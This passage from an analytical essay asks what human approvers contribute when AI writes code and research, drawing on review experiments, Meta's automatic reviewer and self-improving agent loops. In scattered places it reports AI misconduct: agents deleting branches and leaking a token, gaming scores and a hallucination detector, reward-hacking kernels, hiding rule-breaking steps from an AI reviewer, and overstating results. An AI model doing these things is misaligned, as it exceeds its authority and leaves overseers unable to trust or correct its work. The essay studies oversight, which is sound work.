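before counting the reviewer's time. If $h$ is 10, the total value of the adopted changes rises from 450 with the always-yes approver to 712 with the careful one, and the hurried one manages only 495. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which sets out a framework for human oversight, defines effective oversight as reducing how often harms occur and how severe they are. The framework includes harms that people introduce when they intervene. One of the 38 good changes might have fixed a security hole.

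### How far each step narrows the choice

Reviewers see only what the automated evaluator lets through, so another way to compare the two is to measure how much each narrows the options. One bit is one halving. An evaluator that picks one candidate out of 10,000 narrows the choice by

$$\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3 \text{ bits}$$

and a person who accepts nine proposals in ten narrows it by

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{0.9} \approx 0.15 \text{ bits}$$

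By this measure the evaluator does nearly 90 times as much selecting as the person. The careful reviewer in the example does even less, at 0.10 bits. An engineer who picks one of five finalists contributes 2.3 bits, which is a reason to give people several good candidates instead of one.

The measure can understate the importance of a veto, because it counts options without regard to what is at stake. A person who rejects one change in 10,000 narrows the choice by only 0.00014 bits, but the rejected change may be a data filter that would have spoiled months of training. Anthropic's post on Claude Code's auto mode, which hands approval of an agent's actions to AI classifiers, lists incidents from an internal log. One agent deleted remote branches of a codebase after misreading an instruction. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub authentication token to an internal computing cluster. Agents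 also tried to run migrations on a live database. These were actions rather than proposed code changes, but they show why a refusal can matter even after a long series of harmless requests.

The 13.3-bit figure also overstates the evaluator's contribution. If 9,000 of the 10,000 candidates crash, rejecting them accounts for 3.3 of those bits, and almost any test would reject them.

People may deserve credit for the rest, because somebody decided what the evaluator should measure. An engineer who writes a scoring function makes one decision that a computer then applies 10,000 times. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory involvement, in which a person sets the limits before the system runs. They distinguish it from ordinary design by whether the person can watch how the system behaves and revise the limits. The experts who spent months adjusting AlphaEvolve's constraints and rewards would qualify,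 while someone who wrote a timing script years ago and never looked at it again would have a much weaker claim.

The people who wrote the evaluator get this credit only for what they meant to measure. In the certificate experiment that Pu and colleagues describe, the system learned to write insecure code because doing so improved its score, a result that whoever wrote the scoring function hadn't chosen. If a model wrote the evaluator too, most of the credit for the evaluator's design belongs to the model. The substitution test here would be to replace the engineers' scoring function with one that the model writes from a one-line request, run the search again and see whether a worse program wins.

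### What a company could measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators of how far AI has taken over AI research and with what effects. It defines oversight as the extent to which people understand the research process and exercise informed control over it, and the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets.

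Ten of the fourteen indicators bear on oversight, though few of them would reveal what an approver contributes. The other four are AI systems' scores on research tasks, the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance, how a company divides its computing power among activities, and computing's share of research spending. The last column gives Chan and colleagues' rating of how sensitive the data would be to share.

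| Indicator | What it would show about approvers | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in AI-made work, by level of oversight | How many faults their review stops | Moderate to high |
| Human–AI teams compared with AI alone | What people add, if their part is to review | Low to moderate |
| Staged sabotage attempts | Whether oversight catches rare, serious cases | Low to moderate |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Whether they adopt its recommendations largely unchanged | High |
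| How researchers spend their time | Whether they had time to judge | Low to moderate |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Where approval is required | Moderate to high |
| Staff views on AI's usefulness | Whether AI helps them review, in their own opinion | Low |
| Number of researchers and their performance | How many people could review | Moderate to high |
| Misalignment tests | Only how much review is needed | Low to moderate |
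| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Only how much review is needed | Moderate to high |

The defect records would be the most useful. For each piece of AI-made work in a random sample, a company would note whether and how people reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, what defects turned up and when, and how severe they were. A defect would count in the reviewer's favour if it was found during review and against the reviewer if it was found in production. The main difficulty is that companies review risky changes more closely, so reviewed code might have more defects than unreviewed code even if the reviewers were excellent. Chan and colleagues also warn that one company's "review" may be a quick glance and another's a detailed audit.

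Comparing human–AI teams with AI alone on the same tasks comes closest to the substitution test, because no one can reject the AI's work when it works alone. The comparison measures an approver's contribution only if the people on the teams mainly review the AI's work. If they also do tasks of their own, a better team result shows that people are useful, but the improvement could come from those tasks rather than from their approval.

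Staged sabotage is the best way to test whether human approvers can deliver a rare but vital veto. The company instructs an AI system to insert a backdoor or manipulate a result in a sandboxed copy of the company's research environment, then counts how many attempts its oversight catches. That count covers all of the oversight, including automated monitors. To measure what the human approvers contribute, the company could repeat the exercise with every human decision replaced by automatic approval and see how far the detection rate falls.

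A list of permissions is much easier to compile, but it shows only where approval is required. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that "human approval could be perfunctory". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests some remedies that would also produce evidence of what approvers contribute. Approvers could record their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, and give a reason whether they agree or disagree with it. Auditors could then check a sample of the agreements, since a log of rejections can't show which approvals were mistakes.

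### Three changes put to the test

Google would probably have adopted the same Gemini training kernel even if the approver had said yes to everything, because the new rule couldn't corrupt the kernel's answers and had already passed its tests. This is a guess, since Google hasn't published its rejections. People contributed a great deal earlier, when they chose the target and the score. On the third view, this case involved real engineering, but the evidence for it is in those choices, not in the approval.

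Careful review is more likely to make a difference at the approval step when a change to billing code needs two reviewers. Suppose each reviewer is as good as the careful one above, and their mistakes are independent. Each misses 40% of the harmful changes, so both miss 16%, or eight of the 50. If the second reviewer always said yes, 20 would get through. A careful second reviewer therefore stops 12 more harmful changes, but also blocks about 36 more good ones. That is worthwhile if the harm from a bad change is more than about three times the benefit of a good one, which seems likely for billing.

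But two reviewers may not be independent. Baum and Laux distinguish a judgement a person could have reached without the machine from one that depends on how the machine presents the situation. If both reviewers read only Claude's summary of the change, they will both miss whatever Claude left out. Repeating the same model's review may not help either. In paddo's benchmarks, Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs. A two-person rule may also guarantee only one fresh reader, since one of the two people can be the author, as in Anthropic's Claude Approvals.

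The hardest case is a change where the only person involved is the one who requested it. This may be common. Willison reported in July 2026 that Claude Tag, which lets people work with Claude in the messaging app Slack, was landing 65% of the Claude Code team's product engineering pull requests. The requester contributes by setting the aim, but whether their approval adds anything depends on what they look at before approving.

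The earlier example was a request to make Claude Code open files with spaces in their names. If Claude renames the files instead, a requester who tries the change will reject it, whereas the always-yes approver would have merged it. If the fix works but also lets a specially named file run commands, the requester will probably approve it, as the always-yes approver would. Anthropic's training material describes human review as judging intent and risk. A requester is the best person to judge intent but may be a poor judge of risk.

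They may also want the feature too much to look for reasons to reject it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how agents that ask their users for approval blur the line between user and overseer. For such a conflict of interest, Baum and Laux mainly recommend having someone independent check the overall pattern of decisions. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* explains that, at one stage of its security process, Anthropic began letting teams approve their own projects if Claude rated the launch as low-risk enough. The substitution to worry about at that stage is a Claude that rates everything as low-risk.

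### An unstable label and private data

Critics can object that the test makes the label "engineering" unstable. A process might qualify in the morning but not by late afternoon, when the reviewer is tired. The label could also change because the model improved. If only one proposal in 1,000 were harmful, the careful reviewer would stop a harmful change about once in every 1,700 proposals, while rejecting about 40 good ones per 1,000. The reviewer would be as skilled as before, but an approver who always said yes would do nearly as well, or better.

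Because approvers get tired, the test should be applied to a type of change over several months, not to a single approval. A good description should also reflect the effect of better models, since a person who rarely changes the outcome has less influence on where the process goes. It also helps to avoid using one label for a whole company. In an example from Baum and Laux, a self-driving car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. Whether the driver is in control has a clear answer for each of these functions, but not for the car as a whole.

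This reply has a drawback. Chan and colleagues expect that governments may have to decide whether to require a minimum level of human involvement in AI research. Such a law would need a threshold. The substitution test measures how much an approver contributes, but it doesn't set a minimum.

The other objection is that outsiders can't run the test. Companies don't normally publish what their reviewers reject, and the defect records that would show most about an approver's veto are among the more sensitive. Chan and colleagues add that companies, fearing government intervention, could understate how much they have automated. The test can still be valid when outsiders lack the data to apply it, but an outsider who hears only that "a person approved every change" should treat the approver's contribution as unknown. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the most sensitive figures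 confidentially to governments, perhaps as totals for the whole industry, and that independent organisations help to check them.

Some companies may not have the data themselves. At Bashi AI, a coding agent had already taken Adam Manji's place as approver, but it filed the approvals under his name, so nobody could tell from the records. According to Pipeline Mag, the fix is to give agents their own identities. A company that has done this could run a rough version of the test with little effort, using the "observe mode" in Claude Approvals, in which a policy reports what it would decide without enforcing it. The company could write a policy that requires no human approval, leave it in observe mode while its engineers keep reviewing changes, and then look at every change they rejected or sent back that the policy would have let through.

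## Evidence on how well people review AI-written changes

Until companies publish comparisons of that kind, the best evidence on what reviewers contribute comes from experiments, public code on GitHub and a few companies' own reports. The relevant findings are about how often reviewers change the outcome and whether they understand the changes they accept.

### What a 93% acceptance rate can mean

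By default, Claude Code asks users for approval before it runs a command or edits a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, but it doesn't give the number of users, the period or the method behind the figure. The figure covers approvals of actions, not of finished changes.

Anthropic mentions the figure while discussing "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying attention. This may well be happening, but the approval rate alone can't show it. As with code reviewers, someone who refuses requests at random can have the same approval rate as someone who refuses the right ones, so one has to know which requests each person refused.

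Anthropic has a little evidence on this from 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised. It collected them to test the AI classifiers that can now approve actions in a user's place. Employees caught some of these cases by refusing the action, but others were discovered only afterwards, and Anthropic doesn't report how many. The classifiers missed 17% of the 52. Anthropic concedes that switching to the classifiers is arguably a step back for anyone who checks every action carefully, but it has no comparable figure for how often its users miss such actions.

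Such careful users may be rare. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of permission requests with 16 participants, only three said they read the requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request gave too little information to judge (some reports had both problems). For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but even a careful reader can't tell from it what the script will do.

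### Finding a fault that the tests miss

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent experiment. In it, 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automated checks fail, and in two it had a fault that the checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent, and they moved on when they were satisfied.

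In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks and failed to in the other 43. In 34 of those 43 (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had rarely just waved the code through, as the counts for the two rounds of the experiment show:

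| What participants did | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Made a check beyond the required one | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the fault | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it, by any route | 10 | 18 |

The biggest drop is between the first two rows. Many people checked something, but they reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its own code without thinking about what could be wrong with it. After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had done. They didn't check more often in the second round, but more of their checks were relevant, and they were much better at recognising a fault when they saw evidence of it. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but it still suggests that reviewers could improve if companies showed them what they had missed.

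Skill also helped. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

People were more alert just after something had gone wrong. When a hidden fault came immediately after a task with failed checks, participants fixed 12 of 24 faults. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it may not hold up. If it does, people reviewing very good models would be least alert when a rare fault arrived, because they would have seen a long run of correct changes before it.

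The overall success rate of 39% isn't an estimate for professional reviewers, because the tasks were short and artificial, nothing depended on the result, and success ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. One participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. The participants had also requested the code themselves, so they resemble an engineer who is the only person to approve a change they asked Claude to make. An independent reviewer might do better, or might do worse because they know less about the task.

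### Do reviewers defer to the machine?

Automation bias is the habit of deferring too readily to a machine. If it were strong in code review, people would look less closely at code they believed an AI had written. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested this with 32 practitioners from 20 organisations. Each reviewed four Python files while a camera tracked their eyes. People had written all of the code, but some passages were labelled as AI-generated, so the label was the only difference.

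Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60%, or about 15 seconds, for a complex passage of 25 lines. Many said they had been more thorough, but their eyes didn't move in shorter steps, which would have been a sign of closer reading. The longer viewing times are evidence against simple deference. They don't show that reviewers are good at checking AI code, because Khojah and colleagues didn't measure how many faults participants found.

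Two other studies also found that reviews involving AI-written code took more effort. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial at Meta in late 2024, in which reviews took longer when reviewers could see AI-written patches responding to their comments. Engineers' feedback suggested that reviewers felt responsible for checking the patches. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code, though this could be because the AI-written code had more to fix.

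Seeing an AI's review first seems to influence how people review code. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an AI's review to start from. Those who had one looked mainly at the places it pointed to. They saved no time and felt no more confident. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), apparently summarising the same experiment, adds that the AI reviews increased the number of minor problems people found but not the number of serious ones.

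Today's AI reviewers are much better than those of 2024, so they should direct people to more important parts of a change. But as they improve, people have less reason to check the other parts. When Claude reviews every change first, as it does for Claude Code, a person's approval may depend more on Claude's opinion than it appears to.

Tests can have the same effect. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, reports that they find agents' code hard to review and sometimes treat passing tests as a guarantee that it is correct. An approver who does this adds nothing to the automated evaluation that was already done.

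### What happens on GitHub

In experiments, participants review the code because the researchers ask them to. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular GitHub projects. About 61% received no review. Of those that did, 59% had only AI reviewers, 10% had only human reviewers and the rest had both, so people helped review about 16% of all the pull requests.

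In projects that had both AI and human pull requests, the counts imply that a person took part in reviewing 30% of the AI agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. People on GitHub apparently don't give AI code less attention than human code, but they give both very little. The counts may miss some attention, since a project's owner can read a change and merge it without leaving a review.

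About 26% of people's comments on the agents' pull requests in these projects were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% of their comments on human pull requests. A person may write such an instruction after reading the change carefully or without reading it at all, so counting comments can exaggerate how much people evaluated.

Bodkin and colleagues looked at the code of 224 organisations with AI projects on GitHub. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines fell sharply. On pull requests with detectable AI use, it ended at 36% of the early 2024 level, and on the others at 46%. Over the same period, the median regular contributor increased their output of code by 183%, to 2.83 times as much. If reviewers had written the same number of comments as before and spread them over that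 much code, the rate would have fallen to

$$\frac{1}{2.83} \approx 35\%$$

of its old level. The figures are thus roughly what one would expect if reviewers worked about as hard as before while the code nearly tripled.

### Meta's automatic reviewer

At Meta, the number of lines in a typical human-submitted change roughly doubled in one year and each developer submitted 51% more changes, mostly because of AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within a day fell. Meta responded with RADAR, a system that approves low-risk changes without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Meta reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at one third the rate of other changes, and they caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate.

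To get through, a change normally has to pass three filters:

- Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code subject to financial-reporting law.
- A risk model trained on past changes estimates how likely this one is to cause an incident, and only changes below a threshold continue.
- A language model reads the change. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that every edit is of a safe type, such as removing unused code or adding tests.

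A human reviews changes that fail. Some rule-based changes skip the last two filters because people have already vetted the tool that makes them. RADAR also handles some human-written changes, so its record covers more than AI-written code.

The comparison is not like for like, because RADAR picks the changes least likely to cause trouble. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk model with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose people reviewed that 10%, machines reviewed the other 90%, and neither ever caught a single fault. Relative to the average, the incident rates would be

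$$\frac{0.6}{0.1} = 6 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{0.4}{0.9} \approx 0.44$$

so the machines' changes would cause incidents at less than a thirteenth of the rate of the people's. RADAR is usually stricter than this. It typically considers only the safest 20% or 50% of changes from AI tools and the safest 5% from people, and it blocks AI tools whose earlier changes caused incidents. Selection could therefore account for most or all of the fiftyfold difference.

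Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes at random. They also write that safety held up after Meta widened the risk threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, but they give only overall rates, so readers can't compare the periods before and after.

According to a footnote, experts examined all the incidents, and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". The wording is unclear, but it probably means that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught them either. If so, requiring human approval for these changes would have prevented none of the incidents, though it might have caught other problems, such as code that is hard to maintain.

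Human review seems to have altered more AI-written code elsewhere at Meta. RACER, an AI tool for routine code changes, was landing about 3,000 changes a week at the time of the study, and 59% of its changes landed without human revisions. People may therefore have revised up to 41% of them. Some of those revisions were probably trivial, but these reviewers don't seem to approve everything.

### Two research papers that failed

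Judging a research result is harder than judging a routine code change. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that Salvaggio cites as evidence that agents can't yet do research on their own. The experiment used the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when a model's input data has changed. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

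The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with almost no human help. The resulting papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried six measurements of a model's internal workings, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such measurement would help. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

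An approver who accepted everything would have let that conclusion through. At an AI company, researchers might then have dropped a promising idea. No test would have failed and no service would have crashed, so nobody would have had a reason to revert anything.

It is less clear that the approver had to be human. The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human graders, but it listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. The human graders' main contribution was to recognise which flaws were fatal. A different AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the stricter AI reviewer would have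 recognised a good one.

The result is suggestive at best because it rests on only two papers. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem wasn't specific to Claude. They plan to test newer models on more papers.

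### Testing whether people understand what they approved

Nguyen had spent months on the question before grading the agent's answer, but people who approve AI-written work at a company may know much less about the work they approve. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026) of 21 experienced developers who use coding agents, 12 were concerned about losing their understanding of their own codebase, and 13 about subtle bugs getting through review.

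Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would measure understanding directly. Suppose agents wrote most of a new training-data filter that an AI company has adopted. The auditors, who already work inside the company, choose the filter at random or because the records suggest that nobody read it closely. They study the code and experiments without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice.

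For about 90 minutes, the team explains how the filter works, why they designed it that way, how it could fail and what the experiments showed. They may use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions. Each important part needs at least one person who understands it, though nobody has to explain what happens inside a neural network, since no expert fully can. The team passes, passes with conditions or fails. After a failure, the company can't release anything that depends on the filter until the team shows that they understand the filter. After repeated failures, the whole unit can lose its permission to release.

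A company wouldn't need many audits to discover a widespread problem. If a fraction $f$ of the company's projects would fail, the chance that $n$ random audits find at least one is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and it takes 90 to reach 99%. These figures assume that auditors always recognise a lack of understanding.

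Teams would have reasons to hide gaps in their understanding. Bodkin and colleagues want no individual to be punished for a failure, which would reduce the temptation to cheat. Teams could still cram before the meeting, rehearse answers or get secret help from an AI, though the short notice and follow-up questions are meant to make this difficult. Auditors also look for documents showing that the team understood the work when they approved it, but an AI can write convincing design notes as the work goes along. And because one knowledgeable person per topic is enough, a team could appoint someone to learn the answers while colleagues with less knowledge made the decisions. Auditors can turn away people who had no part in the work, but the team could easily give that person a small part in it.

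Nobody has piloted the idea. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month trial with at least 22 audits, which would take auditors about 1,000 hours and the company's staff about 150. They admit that if the trial found no problems, they couldn't tell whether the staff understood their work well or the audits were too weak to reveal gaps in their understanding.

They also consider whether AI could review the changes instead. In their view, AI review is useful, but nobody has shown that it is sufficient, and people still need to understand the systems that do the reviewing. They want human understanding to remain a requirement until a company can make a strong case that AI review is safe on its own. This puts the burden of proof on AI review, which is reasonable where a mistake could do serious harm. But human review hasn't met that standard either. Most participants in the experiment by Dissanayake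 and colleagues failed to fix the hidden faults, and even the advanced programmers fixed only a little over half.

The experiments also support the doubts that Wang and two co-writers from the Claude Code team have about asking whether a person read the code. People can read code, test it, feel confident and still miss the fault. Bodkin and colleagues could agree, because their audits test what people understand rather than whether they read every line.

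The disagreement is about what human review is for besides finding problems. The Claude Code team's own post describes two purposes of code review, finding problems and building a shared understanding of the code, and mostly discusses the first. Automated checks can do much of the work of finding problems. But someone still has to decide which checks a data filter needs and whether such filters can safely go through without a person's approval, and they can't do that well if nobody on the team knows how the filter works.

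## Loops that keep changes without human approval of each one

Some research systems keep changes based on a score alone, without requiring anyone to read them first. The first view holds that human approval makes a process engineering, so by that view these loops should count as self-improvement. Some are at least candidates, but in others the AI agents weren't working on themselves.

### An agent that edits its own code

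The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber once proposed a program that could rewrite its own code, provided it first proved that the rewrite would help. He called it a Gödel machine. Such proofs are almost impossible to find for real software, so the system in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) tests each rewrite instead. It starts with one coding agent and builds up an archive of later versions. Each round has four steps:

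1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. The parent reads its own code and a record of its failures, then edits the code to make a new version.
3. A coding benchmark scores the new version.
4. If the new version works, it joins the archive and can become a parent itself. Otherwise the system discards it.

The archive also keeps versions with mediocre scores, because their descendants sometimes turn out best. Only the agent software changes, not the underlying language model.

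The Chinese technology blog 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, reports that the agent's success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agent had given itself finer editing tools and better ways of handling long contexts, and had started writing several solutions and comparing them. Engineers make the same kinds of changes to coding agents by hand.

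Editing an agent's code is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding might also get better at improving itself. To test this, the researchers also ran the loop with a fixed improver, and the agent reached 39.0% on SWE-bench. So 19 of the 30 points gained didn't require a better improver, and the other 11 may have come from letting the improver evolve. This is some evidence of recursion, but it isn't conclusive because, as Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out, the two runs generally pass through different versions of the agent. The comparison therefore can't show that a later improver beats an earlier one from the same starting point.

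In another experiment, the goal was to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. The agent sometimes improved its score by getting around the mechanism that detected them, without becoming more accurate.

Later systems have developed the idea in different ways. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* found that an agent's benchmark score can be a poor guide to how much further it can improve itself, so it judges an agent by the scores of its descendants. The original system couldn't change how it maintained the archive or chose parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits one successor, Hyperagents, with making the procedure for modifying the agent editable too. Live-SWE-Agent, covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

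These systems often improve less on tasks other than the ones they evolved on. The Mendel Gödel Machine, one of the cases that Chen, Zhu and Zheng examine, went from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks it evolved on, a gain of 42.4 points. On two benchmarks it hadn't evolved on, it gained 10.0 and 13.3 points, which are still good gains but less than a third as large.

### One agent rewriting another for eight days

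The startup Weco AI released AIDE² in July 2026 and described it in detail in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives code and a measurable goal, such as training a more accurate model, and tries edits until it has spent a fixed amount of money. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code and tests the new version.

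The research agent sees a public score for each solution it tries. A private score comes from data it never sees. The agent hands in one solution for each of $T$ tasks, and if their private scores are $p_1$ to $p_T$, its grade is the average:

$$\text{grade} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_T}{T}$$

The loop keeps a rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far. The hidden data makes cheating harder, and the fixed budget prevents an agent from raising its grade by spending more.

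Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the loop kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, higher than the 0.749 for Weco's production agent, which Weco's engineers had developed over two years.

Seven successive improvements sounds like a steady trend, but any loop that keeps the best score so far will keep some changes by luck. Suppose none of the 99 rewrites was any better than the original and the grades differed only through independent random noise. The second version graded would have a 1 in 2 chance of setting a record, the third 1 in 3, and so on. The expected number of kept changes, as Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate, would be

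$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{100} \approx 4.2$$

Weco's two other complete runs kept two and four rewrites, so the average over three runs was 4.3. The number expected from luck should be somewhat lower for Weco, because some proposals crashed and got no grade. Still, the number of rewrites the loop kept is almost no evidence of whether they helped.

The results on four outside benchmarks are much better evidence, since these played no part in the selection. The final agent matched or beat the production agent on all of them, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the tasks used to grade the rewrites. But the version from step 47 beat the final agent on two of the four. The loop kept two more rewrites after that step, which together seem to have lowered performance on those two benchmarks.

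"Eight days against two years" also overstates what the loop achieved. The outer agent that wrote the new code was the production agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, so it was a product of those two years of engineering. It started from a simplified version of a research agent that people had built.

According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, Weco uses a four-level scale and claims only Level 1, at which the loop is more cost-effective than human development. At Level 0, an AI can run the loop, but people improve the system faster. Level 2 requires the improved agent to be better at making improvements, and Level 3 requires progress to keep accelerating on the same budget.

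Srikanth and colleagues did test for Level 2, by putting the version from step 47 in the outer loop and comparing it with the production agent in the same role. Each did three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same research agent. The average final grades were 0.780 for the new agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The new agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40, but they call the result inconclusive because there were so few runs.

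They also looked for false speedups. Each agent wrote kernels and saw only how fast they ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into the training code of three small models and measured how much of the speedup survived. They counted a combination of kernel and model as reward hacking if the score had improved without the intended benefit. This was 55% of the 38 combinations for the original agent, 39% for the version from step 47 and 32% for the final agent. The fall is encouraging because the loop never selected for it, but the production agent's rate was also 39%, so the final agent's lead over it is about three cases out of 38.

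### Research agents at Anthropic and Epoch AI

Anthropic's April 2026 project on weak supervisors also ran without anyone approving each idea. Agents recovered 97% of a performance gap, while two researchers recovered 23%. For example, if the weak model scored 60 and the strong model could reach 80 by learning from correct answers, the researchers' method would bring the strong model to 64.6 and the agents' method would bring it to 79.4.

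In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 shared their findings on a forum and sent their methods to a remote server for scoring. People gave each copy a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without these starting points, the copies soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers. Prescribing a detailed workflow also hurt their progress.

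The agents had developed their methods on chat tasks. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. The second best recovered 75% on mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tried only one method, so this isn't strong evidence that the others would have failed.

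Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating this kind of research is already practical. The restriction to "this kind" is important because Anthropic deliberately picked a problem with a single objective score.

A follow-up in August was closer to real use. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 work on fixing alignment failures, such as deception, in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the tests. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. One Claude model was improving another that was on its way to release, though only as an experiment.

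The main August experiments, on smaller models, did require approval, but from an AI agent, which read every method before it ran. Another Claude model later found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%. In some of these, the agent that proposed the method had hidden a rule-breaking step so that the method would pass review.

Agents have done much worse on a more open-ended problem. "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?", published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

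### The decisions people kept

Nobody approved the individual changes in these four cases, but people made most of the other important decisions.

| Decision | Darwin Gödel Machine | AIDE² | Anthropic, April | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Solve more coding tasks | Get better research results for the same money | Train a strong model with a weak one | Invent a better training method |
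| Evaluator | Coding benchmarks | Hidden scores on three kinds of task | Share of the gap recovered | Comparison with a human method |
| Budget and stopping point | Set by the researchers | Fixed spending per task, 99 rewrites | Nine agents, five days, about $18,000 | Thousands of dollars of experiments |
| Use of the result | Research | Tests against the production agent | One trial on Claude Sonnet 4 | Measuring what the models can do |

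In Import AI (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that the only meaningful role a human played in the April project was proposing research directions. He leaves out that people also designed the score, disqualified entries that had gamed it, and ran the trial on Claude Sonnet 4. Without that trial, a reader could easily have taken 97% as a sign that Claude's own training was about to improve.

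People chose AlphaEvolve's targets too, so a human-set goal can't distinguish loops with approval from loops without it.

### What an approver would have caught

An approver would probably have stopped the Darwin Gödel Machine from getting around its hallucination check if they had read the new code and known what the check was for. An approver who saw only the improved score would have approved the change.

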